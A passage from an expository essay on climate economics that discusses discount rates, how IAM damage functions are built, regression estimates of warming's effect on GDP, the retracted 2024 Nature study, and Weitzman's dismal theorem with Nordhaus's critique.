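In the example, the discount rate starts at 3.7 percent, falls to 2.6 percent for harm 50 years away and 1.7 percent for harm 200 years away, and approaches 1.4 percent in the very long run. Distant harm has almost no present value at the high rate, so nearly all of its expected present value comes from the chance that the low rate is right. Weitzman was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis, but concluded from this reasoning that Stern's rate might prove "more right than wrong".

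This works well when the uncertainty is about facts, such as how fast the economy will grow, but it is less convincing when the two sides disagree about morals. The even odds in the example are then a judgement about how much weight to give each side, and a critic who is confident in the market rate has no reason to accept them. Yet even if that critic gives Stern only a 5 percent chance of being right, the rate for a century ahead falls to about 4.2 percent, so the critic can't ignore him completely.

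### What a survey of experts found

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed experts on which long-term discount rate they would recommend for public projects. One version of the study describes a sample of 197. The median recommendation for a risk-free rate was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters of the experts found that figure acceptable. Individual recommendations ranged from 0 to 10 percent in an earlier version, with a mean of 2.27 percent.

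More than 90 percent of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues would accept a discount rate somewhere between 1 and 3 percent. Stern's 1.4 percent falls inside that range and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent well outside it, but the comparison is unfair to Nordhaus because the survey concerned a risk-free rate, and he was trying to match the return on ordinary, risky capital. The range also leaves much unsettled, since $1,000 of damage in a century is worth seven times as much today at 1 percent as at 3 percent.

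Most of the experts did not use the simple Ramsey rule to choose the rate they recommended. Many wanted official guidance to account for uncertainty, changes in relative prices and other ethical approaches. The agreement on 2 percent is therefore a compromise among experts who reasoned differently. It is useful to a government that needs a number, but it doesn't show that 2 percent is correct. In a later survey on discounting between generations, Nesje, Freeman and colleagues included philosophers as well as economists, and argued that including more disciplines can build broader support for climate action.

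### Is the model "almost a distraction"?

Pindyck (2015) argues in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that once the discount rate is fixed, "the model itself is almost a distraction". He says that someone who believes in market rates should put the social cost of carbon (SCC) near $11, a figure Nordhaus published in 2011, and someone who believes in a very low rate should put it near $200. He reasons that people pay for abatement now, while most of the benefits arrive decades later, so the discount rate matters more than the differences between DICE and PAGE.

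Some DICE results support him. At the same discount rate, the hand calculation for one ton and GIVE both came close to the full model. But even with the rate fixed, GIVE still produced a ninefold range, and an alternative damage function roughly doubled the SCC in DICE-2023. When Nordhaus updated his 1992 model part by part, the changes other than the new δ and η together more than quadrupled the SCC.

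Stern's high figure also had causes other than discounting. Tol and Yohe (2006) agreed that his discount rate was very low but called that choice debatable. They were harsher about the Review for, in their view, counting risk twice and assuming that societies would remain just as vulnerable to climate change for two centuries or more. Weitzman notes that the Review's damage of about 5 percent of output was above the usual range of 0 to 3 percent. Starting instead from Nordhaus's DICE, Dietz and Stern changed the model's treatment of growth, damage and risk in *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk* and found that it then supported deep cuts in emissions.

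Pindyck's claim therefore holds for models that already agree about damage, as DICE and PAGE roughly did. It can't be true of the SCC in general, and Pindyck writes in the same paper that the SCC depends mainly on the chance of a catastrophe, which he thinks the models leave out. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner 2013) recounts Weitzman's later, stronger argument that catastrophic risks can completely outweigh the effects of discounting.

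Dietz and Stern also deny that the Review's case depended on a model. They say its most important comparison was between the physical effects of climate change and the cost of preventing them, and they ask whether that cost is worth paying as an insurance premium. Weitzman found this frustrating, because the Review used PAGE without committing to the results. Leaving out the model also doesn't remove the discount rate, because the present generation pays the premium while later generations receive most of the protection, and someone still has to decide how much their safety is worth.

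### Ethical choices and arbitrary ones

Pindyck lists the discount rate among the models' "arbitrary" inputs and warns that a modeller who wants strict policy can choose a low one. That is a fair warning about how people may use a model, but it doesn't distinguish arbitrary choices from choices made for reasons that others may reject. A choice is arbitrary when the person making it has no better reason for it than for some alternative. Stern had a reason for choosing a δ near zero, and anyone can examine it and reject it. Nordhaus had a reason too. He started from market data, but his choice was as much an ethical judgement as Stern's, because he had to decide that the saving habits of living people should set the weight given to later generations.

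Modellers can handle a choice of this kind honestly by stating it and showing results for several values. US agencies did something close to this when they used 3 percent as a middle figure without claiming it was correct. A reader who disagrees with Stern about δ can try another value and see how the result changes. This works less well for η, because one number represents attitudes to growth, inequality and risk, and a reader may want a different value for each. It works worst for the damage function, because the effect of 5 °C of warming on an economy is a question of fact, and a modeller who picks an equation without evidence can't defend it as a moral conviction.

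## Where do the damage functions come from?

Pindyck wrote in 2013 that the damage function in most IAMs is "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". No economic theory specifies how output should fall as the planet warms, so modellers have to choose an equation, and Pindyck did not think they had been careless. Richard Tol, who created FUND, introduced some of its equations with the words "The assumed model is:" and conceded at one point that his model was ad hoc.

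The modeller then has to choose the coefficients. Pindyck says most modellers set them so that the losses from mild warming match what economists commonly expect: almost nothing at 1 °C, 1 or 2 percent of output at 2 °C, and 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4 °C. Some cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, in support. In 2008, for example, Nordhaus cited its statement that 4 °C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of world GDP. But the IPCC had taken that range from its own survey of several IAMs, so the apparent outside support came partly from the models themselves.

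### How DICE, PAGE and FUND got their numbers

Modellers did have studies to draw on for mild warming, so "made up" is too strong for that range. *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (Weitzman 2010) describes the usual method. An economist estimates what a slightly warmer world would mean for farming, migration, coasts and storms, allows for the cost of adapting, and adds up the losses. FUND calculates the losses by region and by sector, PAGE by region, and DICE with a single equation for the whole world. Weitzman thinks this method is probably the best anyone can do for small changes in temperature.

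*Challenges and innovations in the economic evaluation of the risks* (Rising, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports that cost-benefit IAMs tend to rely, directly or indirectly, on climate impact research that goes back to the 1990s. Modellers often fit their equations to warming of only about 1 to 3 °C. This research also leaves out much of the harm that is hard to price, such as conflict, famine and the loss of species.

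Modellers use judgement to estimate the damages that published studies omit. To reach the 3.1 percent loss at 3 °C in DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus started with about 1.6 percent from a survey of published estimates. They then added 1 percent for tipping points (large, hard-to-reverse changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet) and 0.5 percent for everything else the studies omit. They acknowledge that the 0.5 percent is their own judgement.

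Some of the early evidence is also weak because it came from comparing warm places with cool ones. Weitzman points out that people live very well in places 12 °C warmer than Yakutsk in Siberia. That is a poor guide to a planet 12 °C warmer, where every region's climate would change at once.

### Two curves through the same mild warming

Weitzman tested how much the choice of equation matters by adding one term to the damage function that he took from the 2008 version of DICE. The original gives

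loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²)

and his alternative gives

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

Weitzman decided that 6 °C of warming would destroy half the value of consumption and 12 °C would destroy 99 percent, then solved for the two new numbers, the scale and the exponent, that produce those losses.

| Warming | Older DICE equation | Weitzman's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 1% | 1% |
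| 3 °C | 2% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 4% | 9% |
| 5 °C | 6% | 25% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% |

We cannot tell from economic records which equation is better, because the two differ too little at low levels of warming. At 1.5 °C, the extra term raises estimated damage by less than 0.01% of output. At 2 °C it raises it by about 0.05%, far less than the ordinary difference in output between a good year and a bad one. The gap becomes large enough to measure only at 4 or 5 °C.

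Weitzman based his two round numbers on physical rather than economic evidence. A survey of 52 experts implied that warming of 6 °C would trigger about three of five major tipping points, among them the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. Another study estimated that with 11 to 12 °C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors would probably kill a person. The planet was last about 10 °C warmer some 50 million years ago, when palm trees and alligators lived near the North Pole. This evidence suggests that the loss would be enormous, but not whether it would be 50 percent or 30. Weitzman admits that above 3 °C "anybody's guess here is as good as mine".

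Nordhaus did not use his equation to project beyond 6 °C, as Weitzman acknowledges. But a Monte Carlo simulation that draws a high climate sensitivity can push the temperature above 6 °C, and the model will still calculate a loss. Random draws also can't correct the shape of the equation. Pindyck gives the example of replacing the square of the temperature with its cube. If both versions match the older DICE equation at 3 °C, the loss at 6 °C is about 15 percent with the cube, compared with 8 percent with the square.

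The choice of damage function can determine a model's policy recommendation. In a simple calculation, Weitzman assumed that all the harm would arrive at once in 150 years, discounted it at 6 percent a year and allowed for a small chance of extreme warming. Holding greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million instead of 750 was worth almost nothing with the DICE damage function, but up to 41 percent of consumption with his own. A steep damage function does not guarantee this result, though. When he replaced his values for δ and η with Nordhaus's, the cost of letting the gases reach 750 parts per million fell from about 42 percent of consumption to 1 percent, even though the overall discount rate barely changed. Weitzman had used a δ of zero and a high η, which gives great weight to the chance of extreme poverty, while Nordhaus's δ of 1.5 percent reduces the weight of all welfare 150 years away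 by about 90 percent.

### Can money make up for the damage?

A less visible choice concerns how damage combines with wealth. DICE takes a percentage off output, which suits harm such as dearer food or higher bills for air conditioning. Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, compared this with a version that subtracts the harm from welfare directly. That suits damage to health or to wild species, which extra income can't easily replace. With η at 2, welfare is

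−(1/C) × (1 + βT²) in the first version

−(1/C + βT²) in the second

C is consumption per person, and β sets the size of the damage. C starts at 1, so the two versions are identical today. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, it will be about 20 times higher after 150 years. The first version then divides the harm from a given temperature by 20, because an extra percentage point of consumption matters less to people who are richer, while the second leaves the harm unchanged.

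Weitzman set β so that 2 °C of warming costs 2 percent of today's consumption, and assumed no pure time preference. People today should then give up 0.4 percent of their consumption to prevent 4 °C of warming in 150 years under the first version, and 7.5 percent under the second. When Thomas Sterner and Martin Persson put an equation equivalent to the second version into DICE, the optimal limits on emissions became much stricter, even with Nordhaus's δ. Weitzman sees no strong argument from basic principles for either version, and the record of a mostly cool and much poorer past isn't enough to choose between them.

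### A lower level or slower growth

With any of these equations, most of the loss would disappear if the planet cooled again. If warming instead slows economic growth, as Pindyck expects, the loss would remain even after the planet cooled.

Suppose an economy would grow by 2 percent a year without warming. If warming lowers the level of output by 0.25 percent, people a century later are 0.25 percent poorer than they would have been, but if it lowers growth by 0.25 percentage points every year, they are 22 percent poorer.

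Pindyck gives two theoretical reasons to expect warming to slow economic growth. Some harm, such as deaths and ruined ecosystems, is permanent. Also, money spent on sea walls and air conditioning is not available for research or new factories.

Researchers can use weather records to test whether heat affects the level of output or its growth rate. If there is a level effect, output falls in an unusually hot year, then grows faster than normal until it returns to its old path. If there is a growth effect, growth only returns to normal afterwards, so the economy stays on a lower path permanently. To tell the two apart, researchers have to follow each economy for several years after the heat, while wars, booms and price swings also affect its output.

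### What the regressions found

The study of 136 countries that Pindyck cites is *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012). Dell, Jones and Olken used 50 years of temperature and rainfall data to compare each country with itself in warmer and cooler years, so that lasting differences between countries such as Norway and Niger could not distort the result. In poor countries, a year 1 °C warmer than usual cut growth by about 1.3 percentage points, but they found no clear effect in rich countries. This result is narrower than Pindyck's summary of it, and it is little help in estimating the effect on the economies that produce most of the world's output.

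In *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015) allowed the effect of an extra degree to depend on how warm a country already is. They found that economies grow fastest at an average annual temperature of about 13 °C, so warming helps cold countries at first and harms hot ones. Extending this pattern to 2100 under high emissions, they projected average world income 23 percent below what it would be without further warming. Because the effect is on growth, small yearly losses in hot countries compound into large ones.

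Such comparisons usually remove anything that affects every country in the same year, so that a worldwide recession doesn't look like the result of heat. This also removes any harm that a hot year does everywhere at once. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, instead used changes in the planet's average temperature. They estimated that an increase of 1 °C lowers world GDP by 12 percent, and the first version of their paper put the SCC at $1,056 per ton, compared with $66 in DICE-2023. But the world has only one average temperature, so several decades of data contain few separate events. If an oil crisis coincides with a hot year, it is hard to rule out that the oil crisis caused the fall in GDP.

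Economists could have made other reasonable choices at nearly every step, including how to remove long-run trends, which years to use and whether heat affects the level of GDP or its growth. Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021), in *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, tried 800 combinations and tested how well each predicted held-back data. Many predicted equally well, including some with no temperature effect at all. Among the best performers, the estimates for 2100 from models with growth effects ranged from a loss of 84 percent of GDP to a gain of 359 percent. The estimates from models with level effects centred on losses of 1 to 3 percent, close to those of the older IAMs.

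The data do not establish the large losses that the growth models project, and when Newell, Prest and Sexton allowed for effects in later years, the evidence leaned towards level effects. But finding figures close to those in the older IAMs does not validate their damage functions at high temperatures, because all 800 versions rely on the same small range of weather.

### The Kotz, Levermann and Wenz paper

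In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), the study improved on earlier work by using data for regions within countries, including daily swings and extremes as well as yearly averages, and estimating how long the effect on growth lasts instead of assuming it was either momentary or permanent.

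The headline result was a 19 percent loss of income within 26 years, regardless of emissions in the meantime. This came to $38 trillion a year by 2049. Under high emissions, they projected that world GDP would be 62 percent lower in 2100. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn research, reports that this loss was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates.

The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group that now includes 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that they can use to assess climate risk. In November 2024 it introduced a damage function based on the paper (NGFS 2024). Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* gives the new estimates of lost output as 15 percent of world GDP by 2050 with 2 °C of warming, and 30 percent by 2100 with 3 °C. Both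 are three times the network's earlier estimates, and the second is nearly ten times the loss that DICE-2023 gives for 3 °C.

In one of two critiques that *Nature* published in August 2025, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang (an author of the 2015 study) traced much of the result to data from Uzbekistan. For the years 1995 to 1999, the data set had converted the country's output at market exchange rates instead of rates that allow for local prices. The figures from 2000 on came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, so the record contained a huge jump between 1999 and 2000 that had never happened. Regressions of this kind give extra weight to extreme values, so a few bad ones can shift the whole estimate. Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto* reports that fixing the problem brought the loss for 2100 down to 23 percent, in line with earlier work. The critics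 added that they had not checked all the other data.

Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, objected to the treatment of uncertainty. Neighbouring regions often share weather and recessions, so ten provinces in one heatwave do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent makes the result look too certain. Schötz argued that the result was no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

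Kotz, Levermann and Wenz accepted most of this criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, added a control for long-run trends, dropped growth rates calculated across two data sources and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The estimated mid-century loss fell only from 19 to 17 percent, but its likely range widened from 11–29 to 6–31 percent. The small change in the central estimate is less reassuring than it looks, because they changed the statistical model as well as the data. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the new version still ignored strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The PIK team replied that these correlations weaken with distance.

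*Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the three authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (PIK, 2025), they accepted full responsibility for the original oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review. On the same day, NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account but left its scenarios in place. It promised a new independent scientific committee and an updated method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026, so for at least a year banks and supervisors will have official loss estimates based on a withdrawn paper.

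Even the critics' figure of 23 percent is several times what DICE gives, so the retraction does not show that climate damage is small. It does show that an estimate built from real data can be as fragile as an assumed one, and that the fragility may be harder to see. Anyone can see that Nordhaus's equation is a guess, but finding the fault in the *Nature* paper meant going through the records of individual countries.

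### What better data can and cannot fix

Some critics reject this whole method. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke presents a 2026 preprint by Finbar Curtin and Matt Burgess of the University of Wyoming, who re-examined the work by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, by Bilal and Känzig, and by Kahn and others (2021). They report that a few unusual observations drive the results. They also argue that pooling countries assumes too much, because heat affects El Salvador differently from Iraq, and affected India differently in 2020 than in 1970. Pielke is a long-standing critic of this research, and the preprint is too new for replies from the researchers it criticises to have settled much. But the objection about pooling is serious, because projections to 2100 assume that a relationship estimated on past economies will hold for much richer ones.

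Errors can also come from algebra. Hindustan Times' *Bad Math Could Fuel Climate Lawsuits*, an opinion piece by opponents of such suits, examines a 2025 study that attributed $28 trillion in losses to the emissions of 111 energy companies. The piece reports that the same code gives $43 trillion with temperatures in Fahrenheit and $359 trillion with temperatures in kelvins, which would mean that the estimate depends partly on the zero point of the temperature scale.

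The clearest progress since 2013 has come from studies of particular kinds of harm. Pindyck had already acknowledged good work on crops and deaths, but complained that the damage functions in IAMs drew little on it. Economists now also have statistical estimates of how climate affects labour productivity, crime and energy use. Newer models such as GIVE, which the US Environmental Protection Agency drew on in 2023, build their damage functions from such studies. Rising and colleagues describe the connection between the studies and the models as still incomplete. Global models lack the local weather and economic data that the detailed studies need, and adding up separate sectors misses harm that spreads between them, as when a failed harvest in one country leaves people hungry in another.

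None of these studies has data on an economy after 5 °C of warming, so the choice between 8 and 50 percent at 6 °C remains a guess. Even for mild warming, the effects of a hot year differ from those of a hotter climate. A farmer surprised by one hot summer has no time to change crops, but one who expects every summer to be hot can switch crops or move. That would make damage estimates based on yearly weather too high. But a single hot year does not melt an ice sheet or raise the sea by a metre, which would make them too low. Yearly records alone cannot show which error is larger.

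## What does the dismal theorem prove?

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) argued that no finite amount of data can settle how likely the worst outcomes are, and that this ignorance may matter more for climate policy than the discount rate. Weitzman called its central result the dismal theorem. Nordhaus circulated a critique in January 2009, Weitzman replied in March, and they disagreed for years about what the theorem meant.

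### From an unknown spread to an infinite price

Weitzman's model has two periods, today and roughly two centuries from now. Consumption today is 1. Future consumption, C, is uncertain, and he measures it after subtracting all climate damage. He asks how much people would give up today to deliver one extra unit of consumption to the future for certain. The answer is

price = β × E[C^(−η)]

β is the discount factor for pure time preference, and E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. C^(−η) is marginal utility, the value of an extra unit to someone whose consumption is C. With η at 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much as today if consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to 1 percent. Terrible futures therefore count for far more in the average than their probabilities suggest.

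Suppose first that the logarithm of C follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. The price is then

β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This is finite, and economists routinely use formulas like it. The second term in the exponent is the effect of risk, which grows very fast with s. When η is 2, risk multiplies the price by about 7 if s is 1, 66 million if s is 3 and 5 × 10²¹ if s is 5.

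Now suppose that nobody knows s, and an economist has to infer it from n past observations, which Weitzman loosely interprets as the findings of n studies. He thinks of s as something like climate sensitivity, a number that stretches the whole range of outcomes. The economist starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to values of s before seeing any data. Weitzman makes the prior proportional to s^(−k), so that large values are unlikely but not impossible. The data make large values less likely still, but the probability of a very large s falls only as a power of s, roughly s^(−(n + k)). To find the price, the economist must average the formula above over all values of s. The price for a given s grows faster than any power of s, so the average is infinite.

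The same thing happens in the distribution of consumption itself. Averaging bell curves of different widths produces a Student-t distribution, which looks almost identical to a bell curve in the middle but has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains fat in this sense. Weitzman's proof also covers distributions that would rule out catastrophe if s were known, because uncertainty about s makes catastrophe possible again.

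The infinity can come from extremely low levels of consumption. With η at 2, a scale of 1 and 100 degrees of freedom (very roughly, 100 observations), the probability of an outcome multiplied by its marginal utility shrinks through most of the tail. It starts growing again only when consumption falls to about 10⁻²¹ of today's. The whole world would then be consuming far less than a cent's worth of goods.

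The result also depends on the prior. Millner points out that Weitzman's prior is one of several ways to represent ignorance, and that another standard rule gives an exponential prior, under which the tail falls faster than a power. For the normal curve, this still doesn't make the price finite. The price for a given s grows like e^(η²s²/2), so the prior has to fall faster than this grows. An economist would need to be quite confident about extreme values of s to choose such a prior.

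### A floor under consumption

Weitzman did not believe that anyone would pay an infinite price. To get a finite answer, he put a floor, D, under consumption, at which society in effect dies. He tied the floor to a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people give up to lower a small risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. Here the death in question is that of civilisation, or even of life on Earth. With η at 2, the floor is

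D = 1 / (1 + λ)

Studies of ordinary risks put the value of a human life at very roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. A λ of 100 gives a floor of about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher for a whole civilisation, and a λ of 1,000 lowers the floor to about 0.1 percent. Strictly, the dismal theorem is that, in this version of the model, the amount of present consumption worth giving up for an extra unit of future consumption rises without limit as λ rises.

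A simpler calculation shows how much depends on λ. If a catastrophe has probability q of ending everything, the share of consumption that people should give up to remove the risk, with η at 2 and no discounting, is

λq / (1 + λq)

The answer is now finite, but it depends on λ, which nobody knows how to choose. For a risk of 0.5 percent, the share is 33 percent when λ is 100, 83 percent when λ is 1,000 (the case Weitzman reports), and 98 percent when λ is 10,000.

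Enough data would bring the price to its correct value if λ were fixed, but however much data there is, a high enough λ makes the price arbitrarily large. So an economist who cuts off the tail at some level of disaster can never be sure from the data alone that the cut was harmless.

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, tried the calculation with American figures. He assumed a value of a statistical life of $10 million, or about 200 years of average income, and a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10 °C of warming if greenhouse gases reach 800 parts per million. If such warming caused human extinction, avoiding it would be worth ten years of income per person. He acknowledged that the estimate is flawed because the disaster would be centuries away, which lowers the figure, and would kill everyone rather than one person, which raises it, perhaps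 considerably.

### Nordhaus's simpler version

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, left out the learning from data and simply assumed a shape for the tail. Near zero, the probability density of consumption is proportional to c^k, so a small k means a fatter tail. Marginal utility is c^(−η), though Nordhaus writes α for η. Each level of consumption then contributes c^(k − η) to expected marginal utility, and the total is finite only if

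k + 1 > η

The table adds up these contributions from a cutoff to today's consumption of 1, ignoring everything worse than the cutoff.

| Cutoff | η = 2, k = 1.5 | η = 3.5, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.37 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 1.80 | 666 |
| 0.001 | 1.94 | 21,081 |

The middle column approaches 2. An economist who ignored every future with less than 1 percent of today's consumption would miss only a tenth of the total. In the last column, lowering the cutoff by a factor of ten multiplies the answer by about 32, so no cutoff gives a stable answer. Nordhaus calls this "strong tail dominance" and compares it to setting a building code in an earthquake zone. As planners consider rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance from the fault would normally level off. Under strong tail dominance, it goes from 100 metres to 200, then 400, then 1,000, and keeps growing.

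Nordhaus's version therefore requires both a fat tail and enough risk aversion. Weitzman's version has no threshold for risk aversion because he puts the fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, ln C. A probability that falls as a power of ln C falls more slowly than one that falls as any positive power of C, so his tail is fatter than every case in Nordhaus's family. Nordhaus counts this as another assumption the theorem needs.

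### Would anyone pay without limit?

In his best-known objection, Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that might destroy all consumption on Earth and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, people should pay the $10 trillion even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻²⁰, or even 10 to the power of minus one million. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should. Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

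If utility has a lower limit, its expected value is finite however fat the tail, so the theorem's infinite result disappears. Pindyck argued similarly in 2011 that an upper limit on marginal utility removes the infinite result, and that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on abatement than a fat-tailed one. Millner sorts the criticisms of the theorem into three groups and finds this kind the most robust. He generalises the usual utility function to a family that gives finite answers and, for plausible parameter values, makes policy fairly insensitive to the tail.

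Weitzman readily gave up the infinity. In 2011 he called it a "side show" and said the real problem was that results depend on details nobody can check. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he had also pointed out that Nordhaus was attacking the same utility function he uses in DICE. This point is fair but limited, because consumption in ordinary runs of DICE never comes near zero, so the function's behaviour there hardly affects the main results. For the same reason, those results are no evidence about catastrophes.

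Weitzman (2013), in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon*, described his own theorem as "an absurd result", because no society would pay an infinite amount to keep one ton of carbon dioxide out of the air. He admitted that he had no good answer to why the tail should be fat in the required sense. He still drew a warning from the theorem, which he illustrated with a model that has only two outcomes, an expected one and a catastrophe. Suppose that the expected outcome leaves consumption at 1 and that η is 2. A 1 in 1,000 chance of consumption falling to 1 percent of that level then raises the SCC by about 10 percent. A 1 in 10,000 chance of it falling to 0.01 percent doubles the SCC, so the second catastrophe adds ten times as much as the first despite being ten times less likely.

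People will also disagree about how low a lower limit on utility should be. Millner shows that combining their preferences can bring the infinity back. Social welfare may have no lower limit even if every individual's utility does, and the most risk-averse people, though a tiny fraction of the population, can then dominate the result. He adds that Weitzman and his critics implicitly judge a society by its average welfare, although a catastrophe also changes the size of the population. Millner prefers a rule that counts each life by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed critical level, which reduces the weight of catastrophes.

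### How fat is the climate's tail?

Whether any of this matters for climate policy depends partly on how likely extreme warming is. Weitzman started with 22 studies of climate sensitivity cited by the IPCC in 2007. On average, they gave a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C, and he read off a chance of about 1 percent of more than 10 °C. He then allowed for slow feedbacks that most of these studies leave out, such as methane and carbon dioxide escaping from thawing permafrost. The usual formula is

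S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

S is climate sensitivity in degrees, and f measures the combined strength of all feedbacks. In the formula, equal increases in f raise S by larger and larger amounts, which is why the range has a long upper tail. S is 3 °C when f is 0.6, 4 °C when f is 0.7, 6 °C when f is 0.8 and 12 °C when f is 0.9.

A study of Antarctic ice cores suggested that the slow feedbacks add about 0.067 to f. This small addition raises sensitivity from 7 °C to 11.5 °C, or from 10 °C to 22.6 °C. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5 percent chance of more than 10 °C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20 °C after a doubling of carbon dioxide, and called them "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

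Nordhaus objected to averaging the upper limits of separate studies. In his example, one study has 10 observations of a quantity and another has 10,000. Averaging their 95th percentiles gives an upper limit of about 0.36, while pooling the data gives 0.02, because the large study should get nearly all the weight. Weitzman replied that the climate studies were different models, each of which might be wrong, and not repeated measurements within one correct model. He added that even a 2 percent chance of warming of more than 10 °C would worry him.

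Later evidence has favoured Nordhaus on the size of the risk. The IPCC's 2021 report combined several lines of evidence and gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for climate sensitivity and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. This leaves a roughly 5 percent chance that sensitivity is above 5 °C, whereas Weitzman gave the same chance to values above 7 °C. Adding the slow feedbacks Weitzman included raises the value with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded to about 7 °C, compared with his 11.5 °C.

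But a narrower range does not determine the shape of the tail. In his 2011 article, Weitzman fitted both a fat-tailed Pareto curve and a thin-tailed normal curve to a 50 percent chance of a sensitivity above 3 °C and a 15 percent chance of one above 4.5 °C. The last two columns of the table show both curves refitted to the 2021 range, using a 50 percent chance above 3 °C and a 5 percent chance above 5 °C.

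| Climate sensitivity above | Fat tail, 2011 | Thin tail, 2011 | Fat tail, refitted | Thin tail, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 10 °C | 1.4% | 0.00007% | 0.2% | 0.0000004% |

The better evidence cuts the chance of 10 °C under the fat-tailed curve to about a sixth of what it was. But that chance is now about 500,000 times as high as under the other curve, compared with 20,000 times before.

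Nordhaus tried to use physical evidence to rule out the tail of very high climate sensitivities. Records from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica show temperature and carbon dioxide moving together over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the simple relationship between the two overstates climate sensitivity, and so gives an upper limit. He put this limit at about 11 °C and suggested ignoring anything above 12 °C. Millner describes another physical limit, which is that the planet takes longer to reach its final temperature when climate sensitivity is higher, so warming at any given date may have a maximum even if sensitivity does not.

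Even if temperature has an upper limit, the infinite result returns if consumption reaches zero at some high but possible temperature. The damage equation in DICE-2023, for instance, implies that all output is lost at 17 °C, although this is far beyond the 4 °C at which its authors stop trusting it. Millner cites work by Simon Dietz in which consumption fell to zero in some PAGE model scenarios with a climate sensitivity of only 3 °C.

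### Disasters in the historical record

Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in economic history. He collected data on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and examined every ten-year period. Output per person fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the periods, and by more than half in about 1 percent. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of the worst cases. Only one of 25 great natural disasters in those years coincided with one of the worst economic disasters. That was in Iran, where revolution was the likelier cause.

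He then measured how quickly declines become rarer as they get larger. The exponent was 4.2 for all disasters and lower in some other samples. Taking 3 as a round figure for k, he concluded that the dismal theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

This conclusion looks too reassuring. Nordhaus appears to have measured the slope of the cumulative distribution, which is one larger than the k in his formula. With a measured exponent of 3, the threshold for η would be 3, the top of the range that Pindyck considers reasonable. For declines of more than 70 percent, the exponent was 2.4, with a standard error of about 0.75, so an η of 2.5 could exceed the threshold. That estimate is weak evidence in either direction, because the periods overlap and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

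National disasters may also be a poor guide to a global one. When Liberia collapsed, other countries could still send food and take in refugees. No country's record shows how far consumption would fall if every country were in trouble at once.

### What the theorem leaves out

Weitzman's theorem assigns a value to uncertainty but doesn't model any policy. Nordhaus considers this a serious gap. If the worst asteroid strikes would be infinitely bad but nothing could stop them, that harm should not affect what a government does, because a government should judge a policy by how much it changes the outcome.

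Other critics noticed that the infinite price applies only to the first small unit sent to the future. If people could set aside 10 percent of today's consumption and be certain that it would arrive, future consumption could never fall below 0.1. With η at 2, marginal utility could then never exceed 100, so the price would be finite. Millner proves that, under mild conditions, it is never best to set aside all of today's consumption.

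He doubts that this rescues ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because nobody can send a guaranteed parcel across two centuries of climate change. Cutting emissions only improves the odds. Millner therefore builds a version in which it changes the distribution of future temperatures. The chance of a temperature T falls as T^(−g) in the tail, and consumption falls as T^(−γ). The effect of policy on welfare is finite only if

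g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

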